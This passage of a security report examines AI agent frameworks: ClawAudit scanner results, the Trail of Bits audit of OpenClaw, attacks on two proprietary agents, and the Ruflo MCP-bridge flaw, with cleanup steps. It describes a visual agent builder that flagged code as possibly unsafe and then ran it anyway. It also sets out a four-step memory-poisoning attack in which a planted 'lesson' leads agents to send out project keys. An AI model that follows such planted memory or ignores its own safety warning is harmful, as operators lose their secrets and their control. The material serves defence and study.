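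| Network and communication | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send? | A Telegram web address that OpenClaw copied into an error message |
| Authentication and authorization | May this caller use this function? | The Claw Chain flaw that let a program claim to be the owner |

Zhang and colleagues then wrote rules for two existing scanners and called the result ClawAudit. They wrote 47 rules for Semgrep, which compares code with templates, and 30 for CodeQL, which turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. Many of the rules flag functions that perform a risky operation, such as opening a file, without the usual safety check.

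The scanner's rules were written using only the 229 advisories from before 1 April. They were then tested once on the 217 later advisories, which were not collected until the rules were finished. The later advisories are the fairer test because a scanner can do well on faults its developers have already studied.

There are two ways to score a scanner. If it finds TP real faults, misses FN others and raises FP false alarms, then

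recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP).

Recall is the share of real faults that the scanner finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. A scanner that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall but too little precision to be useful.

ClawAudit raised Semgrep's recall on the 217 later advisories from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Both tools' standard rules, about 2,815 in Semgrep's case, missed most of the advisories. Zhang and colleagues explain that these rules look for the operations of ordinary web applications, which don't load skills or build prompts.

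ClawAudit's new rules worked best on faults with a recognisable pattern. Of the 446 advisories, 15 involved symbolic links that led out of a permitted folder. ClawAudit's rules found 13 of these, while Semgrep's standard rules found none. With either scanner, ClawAudit's rules also found nine of the ten check-then-use gaps.

It did much worse on incomplete denylists, finding six of 16 with Semgrep and eight with CodeQL. An incomplete list looks just like a complete one. A scanner could not have determined from CrewAI's list of forbidden modules, for instance, that ctypes was missing.

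These recall numbers are probably too high. A scanner got credit for an advisory if it flagged anything in any file that the fix changed, even an unrelated line. Adding rules can therefore only raise the score. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because fixes often restructure the code around a fault, and they acknowledge that it can overcount. Running the same rules on similar files without known faults would show how much of the improvement came from chance matches.

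### The cost of false alarms

Zhang and colleagues also ran ClawAudit on the version of OpenClaw from 5 June 2026. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings outside the test files, and CodeQL produced 3,756. The researchers inspected 25 findings from each scanner and judged three from each set correct, a precision of 12%.

At that rate, a maintainer has to examine about eight findings to find one that is correct. If each takes five minutes, reviewing the Semgrep list alone would take about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. Precision over the whole list could be lower still, because the researchers spread their sample across the different rules, and none of the sampled findings from the rules that produced the most findings were correct.

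A finding also counted as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, whether or not it was a vulnerability. One of the six correct findings came from a rule about sandbox modes that are off by default, and OpenClaw's maintainers consider that default a deliberate choice.

All six came from narrow rules, each describing one specific mistake. A project could run those on every proposed change and save the broad rules for an occasional audit. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the broad rules with an analysis of where each value comes from, because many false alarms concerned values no attacker could influence. That analysis is difficult on a program this large. Of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, 21 each failed to finish within four hours, including those for command injection and server-side request forgery.

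### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw announced the results of a broad audit by the security company Trail of Bits, whose researchers used OpenAI's Codex to search for faults and then reviewed the results themselves. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), they confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which they rated two high, 16 medium and six low. None was critical. Several causes kept recurring:

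- Permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next. If a person with limited rights asks the agent for something, and the agent hands part of the work to another component, that component may act with wider rights than the person has.
- The program used several internal names for the same thing. A rule that blocks a user under one name may not apply under another.
- OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource or action and then used a different one, as in the Claw Chain flaws.
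- Long tasks could outlast the permission to run them. If the owner removes someone's access while that person's task is running, the agent has to check again before each further action.

A template for a single function would have trouble finding most of these, because each step can look correct by itself.

OpenClaw fixed every fault that needed a change, both in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support version 2026.7.33. It had introduced long-term support releases for critical work, and without fixes in those releases, people who use them to avoid frequent upgrades would have had to choose between stability and security.

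The absence of critical findings is encouraging, but such a result goes out of date quickly. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* lists 17,675 code changes in the release that carried the fixes, and much of the program may therefore have changed since the audit. The audit was also not fully independent. It was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. OpenAI also employs OpenClaw's founder and, according to SecurityWeek, gives the OpenClaw Foundation money and technical support.

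The OpenClaw project had also listed formal verification among its defences, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property. When Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the code as it stood in February 2026, the repository containing that work was gone, and they could not determine what it had covered.

### Poor code or close scrutiny

OpenClaw has hundreds of published advisories, which could mean that the code is bad or that a great many people are looking at it.

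By its maintainers' count, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. They had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Reports that claimed critical severity were the least reliable, but the maintainers published only 43% of the rest. They blame the invalid reports on incentives, since a CVE in such a well-known project helps a researcher's career whether or not it makes anyone safer.

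AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the security company AISLE ran its automated system on OpenClaw for a couple of weeks in early 2026. The system found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities that the project had disclosed by mid-February, including one of critical severity and nine of high severity.

AI can also find faults in much older and better-reviewed software. AISLE's system found 12 CVEs in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic and has had decades of expert review. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's search of 25 projects led to fixes in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. That search found an average of about 20 issues per project, and Trail of Bits confirmed 24 in OpenClaw. The two searches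 differed in effort and in what they counted, so the figures can't be compared closely, but they show that a long list of faults is no longer unusual for a program that someone has searched with a capable model.

The nature of the faults is better evidence of the code's quality than their number. AISLE's critical finding, which scored 9.4, was in an extension that let people phone the agent. The extension compared the end of the caller's number with a list of permitted numbers, but it accepted callers who supplied no number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. OpenClaw's Twitch extension had a setting for which users could instruct the agent, but the program did not enforce it, a fault that can be found without unusual scrutiny. OpenClaw's extension for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, trusted display names, which users can choose.

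Fort observes that most of AISLE's findings were different failures to verify that a caller had permission. Authorization bypass was also the largest class in Zhang and colleagues' collection, with 77 of the 446 advisories, and Trail of Bits was still finding permission faults in the summer. Repeated failures of the same check suggest that developers had written it separately in many places.

The early code had elementary faults, and heavy scrutiny seems to have exposed them within months instead of years. The code has since shown signs of improvement. Ten of AISLE's 15 findings were rated high or critical, compared with two of the 24 in the later audit, although different people assigned those ratings. OpenClaw also says new reports have dropped significantly, but this could partly reflect its stricter rules on what counts as a vulnerability.

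### From a report to a fix

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* argues that finding faults is now easier than confirming them, rating their severity and writing repairs that maintainers will accept. The programme's first week covered 19 other open-source projects. The company submitted 64 sets of code changes, and the projects had already accepted 37. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight security fixes within hours.

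Incorrect reports from AI tools make this work harder. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless they have guidance, and that the most effective remedy was a document describing the project's threat model. OpenClaw has such a document, and its maintainers relied on the same kind of rules in the dispute over the sandbox default. But such a document also lets maintainers define an unwelcome problem as a feature.

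Fixes can make a program less useful. OpenClaw tightened its allowlists and accepted that this would break some things for people who run one agent on one computer, even though most of the changes protect against other users, a threat those people don't face. Patching slowly is also risky, since attackers reached decoy Langflow servers about 20 hours after an advisory appeared.

### Proprietary agents

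In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues took control of the containers behind two proprietary agents, the GitHub issue assistant and the visual agent builder described earlier. They wanted to know whether proprietary agents, with their stricter coding standards and formal reviews, had fewer weaknesses than open-source agents, whose code attackers can read.

The issue assistant's command filter was much like those in open-source agents. Its developers built an allowlist from the commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests, leaving out ones they considered dangerous. Some of the remaining commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The filter also didn't check for forbidden patterns when a command matched the allowlist, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

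An attacker could also do damage without taking over the server. The assistant often treated a bug report as correct even when its error message did not match the code, so a false report could lead it to recommend a harmful change. Anyone could use the assistant, and it gave detailed replies even when an attack failed, so attackers could practise on their own repositories first.

In the visual builder, the model generated a warning that the code the testers requested might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Users could also run their own code through a debugging page that bypassed the model. The container did not limit outgoing connections. Existing monitoring did not help in these tests because it checked for suspicious outside addresses, and the agents' commands came from trusted internal services.

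Nearly all of this has a counterpart in the open-source cases, but two tests can't show how common such faults are. Even if only half of all proprietary agents had a serious fault, there would be a 25% chance that two picked at random would both have one. These two were not picked at random, either, because the IBM team tests products regularly and chose to write about them. It also did not test open-source agents in the same way for comparison.

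The tests show that closed code and formal reviews are not enough. Open-source and closed agents are also hard to treat as separate groups, because companies often copy or adapt influential open-source agents, as Eykholt and colleagues point out. Public counts of faults exaggerate the difference between them, because a company that repairs a fault on its own servers may never publish an advisory, while an open-source project has to tell its users to update.

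The testers had access to the assistant's source code, which they said saved time but wasn't necessary. Publishing the code probably gives attackers the same small advantage. It also let AISLE, Trail of Bits and hundreds of strangers examine OpenClaw, which outsiders couldn't have done with the IBM team's two products.

### Ruflo and the memory that outlasted the patch

Ruflo is an open-source program that coordinates groups of Claude Code and Codex agents. In July 2026 it provided the clearest example of a fault whose effects can remain after the fix.

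Ruflo's agents reach their tools through a service called the MCP bridge. In the default Docker setup, the bridge accepted requests from the network without a login. Mote reports in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that this gave strangers access to 233 internal tools, including one that runs shell commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, an attacker could open a shell in the bridge's container, read the API keys for model providers, and tamper with AgentDB, where Ruflo stores patterns for its agents to reuse. Noma, the security company that found the flaw, told SecurityWeek that an attacker could also steal conversations and start their own agents.

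The flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The maintainers fixed it within 24 hours, in version 3.16.3. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) includes a 9 July assessment in which CISA reported no known exploitation but judged that an attack could be automated and would have total impact on the affected system.

The new version closes the bridge to strangers. It does not remove anything they have already planted in the agents' memory, as Callahan (2026), in *RufRoot*, points out. An attack of this kind could work as follows:

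1. Before the update, the attacker adds an entry to the memory that resembles a lesson from an earlier task. It might advise agents to send a project's settings to a certain address for checking before each release.
2. The operator installs the update. The attacker can no longer reach the bridge.
3. Weeks later, an agent prepares a release. Ruflo finds the entry, which seems relevant, and puts it into the prompt.
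4. The model follows the advice and sends out the settings, along with any keys in them.

This is a prompt injection with a long delay. The model may be more likely to follow it than text from a web page because it is presented as the agents' own experience. If the operator replaced every key after the update, the fourth step would leak the new ones.

Malware scanners are unlikely to help, because the planted entry is an ordinary sentence in a database. OpenClaw has a similar weakness. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* notes that OpenClaw's memory stores website text, user commands and skill output in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one or setting an expiry date. Someone who wanted to delete only the entries from untrusted sources would have no reliable way to find them.

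### Cleaning up after a break-in

An update repairs the framework's code but does not disable a stolen key, so users of the poisoned LiteLLM packages had to replace theirs. If an attacker steals a key on Monday and the programmer updates on Tuesday but does not revoke the key until Friday, the attacker can use it for all four days.

Suppose the programmer with the four secrets learns that a stranger could have run commands through the agent. A sensible order would be:

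1. *Disconnect the laptop.* Taking it off the network and stopping the gateway ends any remote control and keeps hostile code from sending out more data. This takes seconds and should come before any investigation.

2. *Revoke all four keys with the services that issued them.* The programmer should do this from another device, since hostile code on the laptop could record a new password. The mailbox token should go first, because it gives access to password-reset links, followed by the cloud key, the GitHub token and the model key. The programmer should not put replacements on the laptop yet.

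3. *Rebuild the laptop from a clean image.* This means erasing it, reinstalling the operating system and then installing the repaired version of the framework. Eykholt and colleagues explain that a hijacked OpenClaw session could rewrite the program's own code and settings, and where the user can run administrator commands without a password, it could change passwords and keep control of the computer. An update might leave all of that in place. On a server, the operator can delete the container and create a new one, but any mounted folder or database survives, and the agent's memory is often in one of these.

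4. *Inspect the memory, skills and scheduled tasks before restoring them.* One of the attackers on the Langflow decoys had installed an hourly task, which would have kept running after an update. For memory, the safest choices are a backup from before the faulty version was installed or an empty database. Both are annoying, because the agent forgets the user's preferences, but reading thousands of entries and spotting the false one is harder. Settings need the same attention, in case someone has turned off approval prompts or the sandbox.

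5. *Read the usage logs at each provider.* An attacker can alter logs on the laptop but usually not the provider's own. The programmer should look for unexpected model charges, new cloud servers, changes to code and rules that forward email. An attacker may also have used the cloud key to create a second one, which would still work after the programmer revoked the first. The search should begin on the day the programmer installed the vulnerable version, since someone may have found the flaw before the advisory appeared.

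The programmer can then create new keys, preferably with fewer permissions than the old ones, and give them to the agent. Creating them earlier would risk exposing them to anything malicious still on the laptop or in the agent's memory.

A company that may need evidence should copy the disk before the third step, and should save the providers' logs early if they expire quickly. Revoking a key can break every other system that uses it, which tempts people to wait. Giving each agent its own key makes the decision to revoke one much easier.

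Not everyone who ran a vulnerable version needs to take all these steps. If only trusted people could reach a Ruflo bridge, installing the update may well be enough. If the bridge was open to the internet, it is safer to assume that the keys have leaked. CISA's 9 July assessment found no known exploitation, but an attacker who copied a key or added a sentence to a database might have left nothing to report.

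### Official guidance

Government advice is most specific about versions and urgency. According to BeyondMachines' *Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities Resolved in AI Assistant OpenClaw*, CERT-Bund, the emergency response team of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, catalogued 67 flaws in OpenClaw in February 2026. The article urged users to install version 2026.2.14 or later, a step anyone can take and verify. From CISA's assessment of Ruflo, operators can likewise see that they should repair this flaw before one that is harder to exploit automatically. CISA's catalog adds a deadline for flaws that attackers have already used. But these measures apply to the software, and an operator who installs the right version by the deadline may still have a stolen key in circulation and a false entry in the agent's memory.

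Lists of risks cover more ground in less detail. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of the most serious web application risks, published a similar list for agentic applications in December 2025. It includes unexpected code execution, compromised suppliers and poisoned memory, so a team that worked through it would at least consider the problems behind LiteLLM and Ruflo. The team would still have to decide which memory entries to delete and which key to revoke first.

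A list of risks is more useful when applied to a particular product, as Palo Alto Networks did for OpenClaw with its own list of ten. Under separation of privileges, for example, it notes that a single agent reads untrusted material and carries out powerful actions, using the same memory for both. An engineer could address this by giving the two jobs to separate agents.

MITRE (2026), the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, investigated OpenClaw using ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It concluded that the most dangerous attacks may abuse trust, configuration and the agent's autonomy rather than rely only on low-level bugs. If so, updating alone is not enough to prevent a break-in, because a fully patched agent can still have a setting or permission that gives an attacker everything they need.

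The IBM testers, Eykholt and colleagues, give the most detailed engineering advice. They recommend running agents under accounts with few privileges, allowing outgoing connections only to listed destinations, and using Linux features such as seccomp and AppArmor to restrict system calls and file access. They also want developers to log the agent's reasoning, actions and results together, since an ordinary server log records that a command ran but not why the agent ran it. In the fifth step of the clean-up, such a log could show which document or memory entry started the trouble.

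Eykholt and colleagues doubt that more instructions will be enough, though. OpenClaw's permissions can apply to the whole program, one agent, one session or one tool, with complicated rules about which takes priority. An audit can miss a mistake if the settings are valid but don't match what the user meant. They would rather see researchers supply hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple function call, so that safe operation doesn't depend on every developer and user becoming a security expert.
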